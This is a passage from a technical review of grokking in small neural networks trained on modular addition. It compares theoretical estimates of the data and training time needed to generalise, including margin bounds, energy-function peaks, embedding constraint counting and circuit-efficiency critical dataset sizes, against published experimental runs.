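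The third step uses a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits the error on new examples when a network's predictions are robust to noise in its weights. The number of examples needed grows with the sum of the squared weights divided by s². The network has on the order of p² weights, none larger than one, so the number of examples needed grows as p²/p^(1/3), or p^(5/3).

The result bounds a network's error by about √(p^(5/3)/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. It applies to any network of suitable width that fits its training set with close to the largest possible margin. At p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,640 pairs, or 21% of the table.

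The closeness of this estimate to the measured threshold of between 20% and 30% means little. With the constant set to one, the bound on the error at 2,640 pairs is 100%, and even a sample as large as the whole table would only lower it to 45%. Guaranteeing an error of 1% would take 10,000 times p^(5/3) pairs, which is less than the whole table only for moduli above a trillion. The theorem is useful for its growth rate, which implies that the share of pairs needed should fall at least as fast as one over the cube root of p.

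Mohamadi and colleagues report that their runs support the exponent of 5/3. In their other classification experiments, they trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs, which would be 41% of the table at modulus 113. As the theory requires, the largest weight did not grow with the modulus. But they did not prove that training finds a solution with a large enough margin.

Mohamadi and colleagues used gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight, but there is some reason to expect their result to be relevant to AdamW. Xie and Li, whose work they cite, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a candidate solution to the problem of minimising the loss with no weight larger than one divided by the weight decay. For the reference run, that limit is one.

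They also prove a stronger result for a version of the task in which the network sees a, b and c and judges whether a + b = c. On the order of p² of the p³ possible triples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. But those factors are large at p = 113. With the unknown constant set to one, even a sample as large as the full set of triples gives an error bound 25 times worse than the error from always predicting zero.

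### Features as peaks of an energy function

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, examines what each hidden unit learns and how much data that requires. He divides the training of a two-layer network into three stages. The first is memorisation in the kernel regime, where the output layer fits the training set using the hidden units' random starting features, and the hidden units barely change. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, so some error signal still reaches the hidden units. In Tian's runs at modulus 71, with 40% of the pairs and 15 seeds, the networks generalised with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

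In the second stage, each hidden unit learns independently by climbing an energy function:

E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

In this formula, w stands for the unit's input weights, X for the training inputs, σ for the function the unit applies, and Ỹ for the correct answers with their averages subtracted. To calculate the energy, one adds up the unit's outputs over the training pairs that share an answer, subtracts the total that the same number of average pairs would give, squares the difference, and sums these squares over all answers. A unit has high energy if its output reveals a lot about the answer.

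Tian worked out every peak of this function for units that square their inputs and a training set that contains the whole table. For addition with an odd modulus, each peak is a wave of a single frequency, so the units learn the same kind of feature that Nanda and colleagues found in their trained network. In the third stage, units with similar features begin to push each other apart, and the error signal shifts towards frequencies that no unit has learned yet.

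When the network trains on only part of the table, the number of training pairs per answer varies by chance, which distorts the energy function. At modulus 113 with 30% of the pairs, each answer has about 34 examples, give or take 14%. Tian's Theorem 4 gives the sample size at which the single-frequency peaks survive this distortion. For addition, it is of order p log(p/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure, so the number of examples needed per answer grows only with the logarithm of p.

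The theorem leaves out a constant factor, which makes a large difference at this modulus. With a 10% chance of failure and the constant set to one, the formula gives 794 pairs, or 6% of the table. The constant is the square of a number from the proof, so the requirement rises to 25% of the table if that number is two and to 56% if it is three.

Tian checked the theorem by training networks with 2,048 hidden units on many moduli and some related tasks, with 20 seeds each. Held-out accuracy jumped from near zero to near 100% at a training fraction roughly proportional to (log p)/p. The theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality, so the experiments test how the required fraction changes with p, but not its absolute size.

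Even when the good peaks survive, the hidden units may not reach them, because peaks that correspond to memorising can also exist near the boundary. At modulus 127 with 20% of the pairs, Tian found that Adam reached single-frequency features with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. With a rate of 0.005, it reached solutions that did not generalise, although their energy was much higher. He suggests that smaller steps keep a unit near a good peak, while larger ones let it escape to a higher one. A forecast for a given network and training set may therefore need to account for the learning rate.

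### From growth rates to forecasts

The table below compares the bounds. The figures for the sufficient conditions set unknown constants to one and ignore logarithms, except in p log p.

| Result | What it applies to | Growth | At p = 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (necessary) | Learners that start with no knowledge of the symbols | p log p | 534 pairs (4%) |
| Huang and Li (necessary) | Learners that treat all answers alike | p | 404 pairs (3%) for 1% error |
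| Huang and Li (sufficient) | Sine networks of fixed width | p | 113 pairs (1%) |
| Huang and Li (sufficient) | Two-layer networks with 512 hidden units | width × p | 57,856 pairs (453%) |
| Mohamadi and colleagues (necessary) | Networks in the kernel regime | p² | 6,160 pairs (48%) to halve the squared loss |
| Mohamadi and colleagues (sufficient) | Solutions with a large margin | p^(5/3) | 2,640 pairs (21%) |
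| Tian (sufficient for the peaks to survive) | Units that square their inputs | p log p | 534 pairs (4%) |

The estimates of how many pairs are sufficient range from 1% of the table to more than four times its size. The smallest cannot be right, because it is lower than the 404 pairs that are necessary under Huang and Li's own formula. A bound with an unknown constant is therefore of little use for estimating the number of pairs needed for a particular modulus.

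A measurement at one modulus can determine the constant. If the threshold follows one of these growth rates, scaling the measured range of 20–30% at modulus 113 gives predictions for other moduli. These can be compared with the runs at 53 and 401, which also used a weight decay of 1.

| Growth of the threshold | Forecast at modulus 53 | Forecast at modulus 401 |
|---|---|---|
| p² (constant share) | 20–30% | 20–30% |
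| p^(5/3) | 26–39% | 13–20% |
| p log p | 36–54% | 7–11% |
| Measured range | 30–50% | 10–20% |

A constant share of the table fails at both moduli, since 30% was too little at 53 and 20% was enough at 401. The p^(5/3) forecast fits well at both. The p log p forecast fits at 53 but only just overlaps with the measured range at 401. The test is rough because it has only three moduli, wide gaps between training fractions and limited training time, but it favours a threshold that grows more slowly than the table.

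In Bi and colleagues' results, the boundary instead stayed near 42% of the pairs. If the number of examples needed had grown as p^(5/3), the boundary would have fallen from 42% at modulus 149 to 30% at modulus 397. With p log p growth, it would have fallen to 19%. Their fixed budget gave larger moduli fewer passes through the data, which may explain the difference. Repeating the sweep with the same number of passes at every modulus would show whether the share stays constant.

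The bounds also don't account for much of how the network is trained. Gromov found that the training fraction at which generalisation time rises abruptly depends on the optimiser, and that momentum (carrying over part of each step into the next) lowers this fraction considerably. A bound that covers every large-margin solution is the same with or without momentum. The bounds also don't give a general way to tell easy tables from hard ones. Gromov points out that there are p^(p²) possible p × p tables and that almost all of them are random, with no rule to find. He writes that it is unclear how to predict which of the structured tables will generalise on a given network.

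None of these results gives a number of training steps. The coverage and weight-counting arguments do not involve time, and the margin bound describes a network that has already reached a good solution. Tian's theory does describe how training proceeds, and it implies that weight decay sets the speed of feature learning once the output layer has fitted the data. But he states that it does not cover how long the network takes to pass from one stage to the next.

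## Estimating data and time by counting constraints on the embeddings

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory that estimates both the data threshold and the training time. It treats each training example as a constraint on the network's embeddings, the vectors it learns for the numbers. In this theory, the data threshold is the amount of data at which the constraints leave only one possible arrangement of the embeddings, and the training time is how long the embeddings take to move into that arrangement.

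### A network that adds vectors

The theory describes a very simple network that gives each number k from 0 to p − 1 its own embedding Eₖ, adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer. The task is ordinary addition, so the answers run from 0 to 2p − 2. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so there are p(p + 1)/2 distinct pairs. In the version the theory fits best, the decoder has to output a fixed random vector for each answer, so the vectors for 4 and 5 don't help predict the vector for 6.

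Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. Once the network fits both, its decoder maps E₆ + E₈ and E₅ + E₉ to the same output. If the decoder maps different inputs to different outputs, the two sums must be equal. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, with E₆ and E₈ at opposite corners.

Parallelograms also explain how the network generalises. Suppose 5 + 9 is a held-out pair, but other training examples have forced E₅ + E₉ to equal E₆ + E₈. The decoder has already learned to map that vector to 14, so it gets the new pair right.

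Liu and colleagues measure this structure with the representation quality index. It is the number of parallelograms the trained embeddings form, within a small tolerance, divided by the number the full addition table allows. Evenly spaced embeddings score 1, and random ones almost always score 0.

### Adding the numbers 0 to 3

With p = 4 there are ten pairs, and only three equations are possible:

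- E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, from the pairs that add up to 2
- E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂, from the pairs that add up to 3
- E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂, from the pairs that add up to 4

Adding the first and third equations gives the second, so only two of the three are independent (the system has rank two). Every coordinate of the embeddings obeys the same equations, so it is enough to look at one. Four unknowns and two independent equations leave two free choices, the position of E₀ (the shift) and the step from each number to the next (the scale). The step is the same throughout, so the embeddings are evenly spaced.

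The four examples 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 supply the first two equations, so they fix this arrangement. But they don't help with any held-out pair, because the other six pairs add up to 0, 1, 4, 5 or 6, and the decoder hasn't been trained on the right output for any of these sums. Adding 1 + 3 to the training set would train it on the output for 4, and it would then get 2 + 2 right as well. Getting the whole table right takes nine of the ten pairs, because the training set must include all seven possible sums and supply two independent equations.

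### The data threshold

For any p, the training set determines the embeddings up to shift and scale once it gives p − 2 independent equations. A group of k examples with the same sum gives k − 1 equations, so the total is the number of examples minus the number of different sums, though some equations may follow from others.

A carefully chosen training set needs only p examples (all the pairs that add up to p − 2 or p − 1), but a random one needs more. With p = 10 there are 55 pairs, and 22 random pairs (40%) contain 13.7 different sums on average. That gives 22 − 13.7 = 8.3 equations, just above the eight required.

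Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set fixes the arrangement of the embeddings, and found that it rose sharply at about 40% of the data. They then trained real networks and recorded how many steps the representation quality index took to pass 0.95. This number also changed sharply at about 40%. The theory therefore predicted the threshold without any constant fitted to the training runs.

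However, this threshold is for the embeddings, not accuracy. With 22 random examples, about 11 of the 33 held-out pairs have a sum that never occurs in training, so held-out accuracy would be about two thirds even with perfect embeddings. Liu and colleagues predicted accuracy directly by counting the pairs whose embeddings add up to the same vector as a training pair's. Their predictions matched the measured accuracy well when each embedding was a single number. They did not expect the method to work as well in higher dimensions, where a network can generalise using a few well-organised coordinates while the rest remain disordered.

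The same approach works less well for S3, the table of the six ways to reorder three objects. The order of the inputs matters here, so deriving a new parallelogram takes three known ones, compared with two for addition. The threshold was about 50% of the 36 pairs. Measured accuracy was often higher than predicted, so the networks must also have generalised in a way the theory leaves out.

Training does not always find the arrangement that the data allow. Liu and colleagues trained networks on six of the ten pairs at p = 4, enough to supply all three equations. Some networks satisfied all three, but others satisfied only one or none, so the theoretical threshold is best read as a minimum.

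For large moduli, this minimum is far too low. The theory's closest case to the reference run is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 112, which has 6,441 distinct pairs. About 250 random pairs, or 4%, provide the 111 equations required, but the reference networks failed with ten times as many examples. The minimum also grows roughly in proportion to p, at about 2.2 examples per number, whereas growth of p^(5/3) better fits the thresholds measured at moduli 53, 113 and 401.

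In *GenEFT*, Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024) count bits of information instead of equations. Their tasks are yes-or-no relations between 30 items, such as whether two numbers leave the same remainder after division by 3. Describing that relation takes about 48 bits, and each example supplies at most one. If each example reveals one of these bits at random, revealing 90% of the bits takes 108 of the 900 pairs (12%). Accuracy in their trained networks roughly followed the predicted curve but needed somewhat more data to rise. The gap was smallest when the decoder's design already suited the relation, so some of the data is needed to learn what kind of rule applies.

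### The training time

To estimate the time, Liu and colleagues replace the network's real loss with a simpler one that depends only on the embeddings:

ℓ = (average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² over the training parallelograms) / (sum of |Eₖ|² over all numbers)

The numerator is zero when every parallelogram closes exactly. Without the denominator, the embeddings could lower the loss simply by shrinking to zero.

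Under gradient descent on this loss, any departure from the final arrangement is a mixture of fixed patterns, and each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own rate. The rates are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the parallelogram equations. Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or rescaling the embeddings leaves every equation satisfied. The slowest pattern that has to disappear has the third-smallest eigenvalue, λ₃, and shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/(λ₃η) steps, where η is the embeddings' learning rate.

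The same matrix also determines the data threshold. If the training set provides too few independent equations, a third eigenvalue is zero, so one pattern never shrinks and the estimated time is infinite.

In the p = 4 case, extra data speeds up training. Suppose the squared lengths of the embeddings add up to 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. With the four examples above, λ₃ is 5 − √5, or 2.76, and the slowest pattern shrinks by a factor of e every 362 steps. Adding the examples 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 supplies the third equation. This equation is redundant for the threshold, but it raises λ₃ to 4 and cuts the time to 250 steps.

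The estimate depends on which examples are in the training set as well as how many there are. Two sets of the same size can have different values of λ₃, and a forecaster can calculate both values before training starts. In principle, these differences could explain some of the variation between runs that use different random training sets.

At p = 10, the real embeddings moved along paths similar to the predicted ones and took about 3/(λ₃η) steps to become evenly spaced. By then, the slowest pattern should have shrunk to 5% of its original size. The real networks also took longer with less data, as the theory predicts. But Liu and colleagues describe the agreement on times as only qualitative, and they give no average error to compare with other forecasts.

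The number of steps also depends on the scale of the embeddings. At a learning rate of 0.001, for ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 112 with every pair in the training set, 1/(λ₃η) is at least 18,000 steps if the embeddings' squared lengths add up to 1, and at least two million if they average 1. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, not Adam. A forecast for a new set-up would therefore need at least one measured run to set the scale.

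### When the decoder learns too

The derivation assumes that the decoder changes extremely slowly, so the embeddings must adapt. In practice both learn at once, and a fast decoder can memorise the training pairs while the embeddings are still disordered. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay, then sorted the runs into four phases using an accuracy threshold of 90% and a limit of 100,000 steps.

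| Phase | Fits the training set | Generalises | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | None to measure |
| Confusion | No | No | None to measure |

A fast, capable decoder led to memorisation, and a fast decoder with too much weight decay led to confusion. Grokking occurred between the comprehension and memorisation phases. Networks generalised soonest when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder. Networks with an extremely slow decoder still generalised, but late. The effective theory cannot predict where the boundaries between these phases lie because it contains no decoder.

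Baek and colleagues added one for a simplified case. They followed two embeddings that should end up in the same place, with a decoder that multiplies its input by a matrix. There are two ways to give both embeddings the same output. The embeddings can move together, which produces a useful representation, or the decoder can become insensitive to the difference between them, which amounts to memorising. The starting values and the two learning rates decide which happens first. For random starting values, the probability that the embeddings meet is

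(2/π) arctan( (s_D/s_E) √(η_E/(2η_D)) )

where η_E and η_D are the learning rates of the embeddings and decoder, and s_E and s_D are the typical sizes of the initial separation and the decoder's initial response to it. With equal learning rates and equal sizes, the probability is 39%. Making the embeddings learn ten times faster than the decoder raises it to 73%.

The experiments do not clearly support this formula. It depends on the ratio of the two learning rates, so raising the embeddings' learning rate should always help. But Baek and colleagues describe the boundary they measured as a limit on the product of the two rates, at about 10⁻⁷, which would mean that raising the embeddings' rate can prevent generalisation. Their formula does correctly predict that the decoder's weight decay leaves the boundary unchanged, at least for the three relations they tested.

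### Adding weight decay

The effective loss does not include weight decay, although the reference set-up failed to generalise without it. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, derived equations for the embeddings that include weight decay. He proved that, for squared loss and very small learning rates and weight decay, a network that has fitted its training set keeps fitting it while its weights move in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

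For a two-layer network, he then assumed that the second layer always has the smallest weights that fit the training set, given the current embeddings. The embeddings then move so as to reduce the total squared size of both layers. This tends to organise them, because an organised arrangement lets the second layer fit the same examples with smaller weights. The embeddings move at a speed proportional to the weight decay, so doubling the weight decay halves the predicted time.

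Musat simulated these equations for addition modulo 37 with 70% of the pairs. Held-out accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the embeddings formed circles. This task is closer to the reference task than ordinary addition at p = 10, but the time comes from a simulation, not a formula. The equations also require more hidden units than training examples. His network met this requirement, with 512 units for about 492 examples, but the reference network doesn't, with 512 for 3,831. The equations also don't cover cross-entropy.

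Weight decay is not always necessary for generalisation. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained a two-layer network without weight decay on 80% of the modular addition pairs, and it reached perfect held-out accuracy. Because the network had so much data, this result doesn't show that one near its threshold could do the same.

### Circles instead of parallelograms

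The parallelogram rule fails for modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, it would require the steps from E₀ to E₁, from E₁ to E₂, and so on through E₁₁ back to E₀ to be equal. These twelve steps return to their starting point, so they sum to zero, and if they are equal, each must be zero. All the embeddings would then coincide, and the decoder could not tell the numbers apart.

Networks avoid this by placing the embeddings on circles. On the clock, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8. Adding the positions of 3 and 5 as vectors gives a vector of length 1.73 pointing towards 4 o'clock, while adding 2 and 6 gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction. The two sums differ, so the four points do not form a parallelogram, but a decoder that uses only the direction gives the same answer for both.

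Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, found this pattern in networks trained on addition modulo 17 with two-dimensional embeddings. At each of four weight-decay settings, at most 18 of 100 networks ended with their embeddings in a circle. These networks averaged 60% to 77% held-out accuracy, depending on the setting, compared with 18% to 52% for the others. Many of the others had formed grids, which do contain parallelograms, and those with fewer flaws in their grids were more accurate.

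Reading a sum by its direction is called the *Pizza* algorithm because the decoder divides the plane into slices. The rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found is called *Clock*. According to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), networks can switch sharply between the two as their width and attention strength change. Liu and colleagues suggested extending their theory by treating two sums as equal if they fall in the same slice. But the slices depend on the trained decoder, so a forecaster could not write down the equations before training.

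Other researchers have fitted equations of motion to networks during training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tracked the strength of every possible circle in networks learning modular addition. Usually three to five survived, and circles that were stronger at the start survived more often. A set of linear differential equations fitted their growth and decay well. The coefficients came from the training runs, so the equations describe a run but don't predict its length in advance. *Neural Embeddings Evolve as Interacting Particles* (Mehta, Liu and Tegmark) used a second network to learn the force between embeddings. It found attraction like that in the 2022 theory at short range, but also repulsion, which the theory lacks.

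At larger moduli, the evidence for the link between structure and generalisation is better than the evidence for the formulas. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026), a measure of loops in the embeddings at modulus 197 rose from 0.08 to about 0.3 when the networks generalised. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) found that the data threshold of a transformer with about 12,000 weights depended more on the modulus than on the structure of the task. This result is consistent with a count based mainly on the number of embeddings, but neither paper's result tests the predicted threshold or the eigenvalue estimate.

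The embeddings may also finish organising after accuracy has risen. Hwang and Park found that networks generalised as their predictions began to respect rules such as a + b = b + a, and that the clear geometric pattern usually appeared later. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* likewise reports that the embeddings become compressed only after the jump in accuracy. In such networks, even a correct estimate of when the embeddings settle would overestimate the time needed to generalise.

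## Estimating a critical dataset size from competition between two solutions

Counting constraints shows how much data it takes to determine the right answers, but it doesn't account for the network's ability to memorise instead. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares the weight norm needed for memorising and for generalising. In their theory, memorising needs a larger norm with every added example and generalising does not, so the two need the same norm at some training set size, called the critical dataset size. With weight decay and enough training, a network should generalise if its training set is much larger than this and memorise if it is much smaller.

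### What each solution costs

A network that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores. Larger scores need larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Training settles where these two forces balance.

Varma and colleagues call one solution more efficient than another if it produces scores of the same size with a smaller weight norm. A network can contain both a memorising and a generalising solution and add their scores together. One solution can then grow while the other shrinks without changing the network's scores on its training set, and weight decay pushes the network towards the combination with the smaller weight norm.

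Suppose a network fits 1,000 examples with the least total weight possible, and the experimenter adds one more. The network needs extra weight only if it gets the new example wrong. A memorising solution gets nearly every new example wrong, so it needs more and more weight as the training set grows, while a generalising solution gets them all right and needs no more. Memorising should therefore take less weight than generalising for a handful of examples and more once the training set is large enough, although a small table may have too few cells to reach that size.

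A simplified example shows how sensitive the critical dataset size is to the weight norm of the generalising solution. Suppose each memorised pair adds one unit to the squared weight norm, and the generalising solution has a squared norm of 1,000 units however much data there is. The critical dataset size is then 1,000 pairs. If another run finds a generalising solution with a norm 41% larger, its squared norm is about 2,000 units and the critical size roughly doubles. Real networks need not follow this rule, and Varma and colleagues give no formula for the weight norm that memorising requires.

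### Why generalisation comes late

The difference in cost explains why a network would end up generalising, but not why it memorises first. For that, the theory needs three ingredients:

- a memorising and a generalising solution that both fit the training set
- a generalising solution that is more efficient
- a generalising solution that the network learns more slowly

Varma and colleagues checked that these are enough by simulating two fixed lookup tables, each with an adjustable strength. The memorising table was right on the training examples and confidently wrong on the others, and it needed twice as much norm as the generalising one. They slowed the generalising table by giving it a much smaller starting value. Gradient descent strengthened the memorising table first. The generalising table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and then replaced it. When the generalising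 table was the one that needed more norm, held-out loss never fell. When both tables learned equally fast, there was no delay.

This simulation reproduces the order of events in a real network, but it cannot predict how long they take, because the experimenters chose its learning speeds. In a randomly picked run of a real network at modulus 113, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm was at its highest. By step 1,500, the generalising part of the right answer's score had overtaken the memorising part. Held-out loss started to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Varma and colleagues counted the component of the output that matches the waves of the rotation method as generalising and everything else as memorising. They note that this tends to overestimate the generalising part.

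The theory does not explain why generalising solutions take longer to learn, so it gives no formula for the delay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* gives one based on the weight norm.

### Predictions near the critical size

Weight decay penalises the norm of both solutions at the same rate, whatever its strength, so Varma and colleagues predict that its strength does not affect the critical dataset size, although it may affect how long training takes. This holds only if the ratio between the norms the two solutions need to produce a given score is the same for large and small scores. Stronger weight decay leads to smaller scores, so if memorising needed less norm relative to generalising at small scores than at large ones, stronger weight decay would raise the critical size.

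The theory allows two outcomes when the two solutions have nearly equal norms. Suppose multiplying all the weights of a solution by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. A solution with norm P at strength 1 then has norm w^(1/κ) × P at strength w. Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is 2 or more, the combination with the lowest norm uses only the more efficient solution. If κ is below 2, it uses both, with strengths proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). Their simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a solution with twice the norm P gets one eighth of the strength.

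A network trained on a dataset near the critical size should generalise partly if κ is below 2, and either fully or not at all if κ is 2 or more. In a plain ReLU network without bias terms, κ equals the number of layers. The theory does not determine which case applies to a transformer, so Varma and colleagues had to find out by experiment.

### Three tests at modulus 113

Their network and training recipe were almost the same as in the reference run, except that they varied the weight decay in some experiments.

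Varma and colleagues measured the norm needed for memorising by training networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find. For generalising, they used large training sets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the output matched the waves of the rotation method. They varied the seed, the weight decay and the amount of data, then compared the norms of networks with similar scores. As predicted, the norm rose with the size of the training set only in the memorising networks.

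The norms varied a lot between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones. Memorising random answers is also an imperfect substitute for memorising true sums, because a network can store the true answers to a + b and b + a together. With 1,500 randomly chosen pairs, that leaves only about 6% fewer answers to store. Varma and colleagues did not use these measurements to calculate a critical size, so the test supports the direction of both trends but doesn't check where they cross.

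Their second test checked the theory's prediction that a network that has generalised will return to memorising if it is trained further on fewer examples than the critical size. They call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table, then continued training them on a random part of it, using seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs and ten seeds for each. On the smallest sets, training accuracy stayed at 100%, but accuracy collapsed on the remaining pairs, even though the networks had been trained on them earlier.

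Accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero, and the curves for different weight decays almost coincided. Nine other tasks gave broadly similar results, and in most of them the transition point did not depend on weight decay either. This is good evidence for a prediction that was not obvious beforehand.

In the third test, Varma and colleagues looked for partial generalisation, or semi-grokking, in networks trained from scratch. They used 20 training set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs (12% to 16% of the table), with ten seeds for each. At least six of the 200 runs had clearly settled at partial accuracy when training stopped, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues expect many of the six would also have generalised fully with more training, so these runs do not prove that a network can end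 up with a mixture of the two solutions.

One run with 1,532 pairs, chosen as an illustration, reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. At the speed of the reference run, those 18 million steps would take about 28 hours on one graphics card.

In the reference set-up, networks trained on 20% of the pairs failed to generalise in 40,000 steps. The network in this run was nearly identical and generalised with 12%, so the failure at 20% was almost certainly due to the step budget. The time this run took is also close to a simple extrapolation from the reference run, which took 10,000 steps at 30%. At the rate seen in the S5 experiments, that would grow to 4 to 15 million steps at 12%. One hand-picked run cannot confirm that rate, and Varma and colleagues describe the growth as faster than exponential.

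### Weight decay within a step budget

The critical dataset size is independent of weight decay in the end state of training. When training steps are limited, weight decay can determine whether a network generalises at all, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' runs at modulus 53. With the data and number of steps fixed, Ootani found that increasing weight decay first raised the share of runs that generalised from 20% to 90%, then reduced it to zero.

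These results are compatible with the theory. Stronger weight decay speeds up the move to the more efficient solution, so more runs complete it before training ends, but if weight decay is too strong, the network cannot even fit its training set. However, Varma and colleagues tested the prediction only on networks that had already generalised. Testing it on networks trained from scratch near the critical size would take millions of steps for each weight decay value.

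The theory also needs some weight decay, but networks such as the one in Power and colleagues' division run generalise without any. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have a similar, weaker preference for efficient solutions. That would not obviously explain the report in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) that networks trained without weight decay can lose generalisation after about 10 million steps, even when their training set has not been reduced.

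### Two thresholds for the same task

The critical size depends heavily on the starting weights, so it can't depend only on how efficient the two solutions are. Varma and colleagues found a held-out accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs when training started from a network that had already generalised. A run that reached about the same accuracy from random weights used around 2,000 pairs. The lower figure is rough because neighbouring dataset sizes in that experiment were about 25% apart, but that is too little to explain a twofold gap.

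Insufficient training could explain some of it, since networks that start from scratch can stay at partial accuracy for millions of steps. Another cause is that there are many generalising solutions, which use different key frequencies, for example, and probably need different norms. Training on the whole table may lead to a more efficient solution than training on 2,000 pairs does. In the simplified example above, a 41% difference in norm would double the critical size.

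Varma and colleagues also found support for this explanation when they trained networks on the same small training sets from both starting points. The networks that had already generalised always ended with a lower training loss, so better solutions existed that training from random weights did not find.

Tian's energy function, which has generalising and memorising peaks, suggests how this could happen. A hidden unit already on a generalising peak can stay there as long as the peak exists, while a randomly initialised unit may climb a different one. Tian attributes the loss of generalisation on reduced data to a change in these peaks.

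Varma and colleagues called the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which solutions a network finds. In their runs from scratch, for example, one network generalised fully with 1,532 pairs, while another was at 70% with about 2,000. The critical size is therefore better thought of as a range. For this network at modulus 113, training on roughly 1,000 to 2,000 pairs can lead to different outcomes depending on where it starts.

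### How the critical size changes with width

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to networks of different sizes in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with seven widths from 32 to 64, training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 pairs and 11 seeds for each combination. Reaching nearly perfect average held-out accuracy took 3,000 pairs at width 64 and 4,000 at width 32. The widths in between followed the same trend, with wider networks needing less data. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports the opposite trend for language tasks.

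Huang and colleagues define "critical dataset size" as the size at which accuracy becomes nearly perfect, which is larger than the size at which the two solutions have equal costs. Below the critical size, they found a band of partial generalisation spanning about 1,000 pairs at every network width. Some of this band may come from averaging successful and failed seeds, but individual runs also stopped at partial accuracy.

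Doubling the width therefore reduced the number of pairs by a quarter. If another doubling had the same effect, the number would be 2,250 at width 128, the width of the reference network. But Nanda and colleagues' networks of that width did not generalise within 40,000 steps when trained on 2,554 pairs. The trend may level off, or the training in the two experiments may differ too much to compare them. Either way, extending the trend by even one doubling does not reliably predict the result for the reference set-up.

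Very narrow networks behave differently because they cannot memorise the whole training set. Huang and colleagues measured this limit by training on random answers for all 12,769 pairs and counting how many each network got right. The number rose with width. Combining it with the critical size gives four kinds of run:

| Size of the training set | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than it can memorise | Memorises some pairs, then generalises at least partly | Width 8, 3,000 pairs |
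| Well below the critical size | Memorises only | Width 32, 2,600 pairs |
| Just below the critical size | Memorises, then generalises partly | Width 32, 3,000 pairs |
| Above the critical size, but small enough to memorise | Memorises, then generalises fully | Width 64, 3,000 pairs |

Held-out accuracy therefore does not always rise with network width. With 2,600 pairs, networks of width 24 to 40 had zero held-out accuracy, while narrower and wider networks both partly generalised.

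*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* disputes one of these boundaries. Its networks learned modular division from half of the pairs, and small ones generalised without a delay even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise. The paper explains this by a competition in time instead of norm, in which a delay appears only if a network is large enough to memorise faster than it generalises. It measured the two times separately, using random answers for memorising. Across ten moduli, the network size at which the two times were equal had almost the same ranking as the size at which the delay began (rank correlation 0.988). But the predicted size was typically about 48% too high, and the error changed with the training settings. The method also doesn't predict how much data a network needs, only the network size at which a delay appears.

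Other training data can matter as much as width. When Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition pairs with at least as many subtraction pairs that had random answers, networks had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on addition. They argue that the random answers can only be memorised, which leaves a small network no room for the general solution.

### Generalising below the threshold with a teacher

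Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, changed what the network learned from instead of the network itself. They trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the pairs at modulus 113 until it generalised, then used it as a teacher for a second network at modulus 107. In this method, called knowledge distillation, the student learns from both the correct answers and the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible answers. The student matched the teacher's output at the operation symbol, before the input for the modulus, so that it would learn about addition in general.

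Without a teacher, networks trained with AdamW generalised on 30% of the pairs but not on 25%, and those trained on 20% still failed after 30,000 steps. With a teacher, students generalised quickly on both 25% and 20% (about 2,290 pairs), even without weight decay, although weight decay improved their accuracy. Continuing to train the teacher at modulus 107 also led to fast generalisation. When the data were below the supposed threshold, its accuracy rose from about 92% to 100% around step 28,000.

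Singh and colleagues describe 25% as a critical threshold below which generalisation is impossible without such help, but their experiments show only that it did not happen within the training budget. Varma and colleagues' run with 12% of the pairs took 18 million steps, 600 times as many as Singh and colleagues' longest run. The teacher certainly saves time, but the experiments don't show that generalisation below the threshold is impossible without it.

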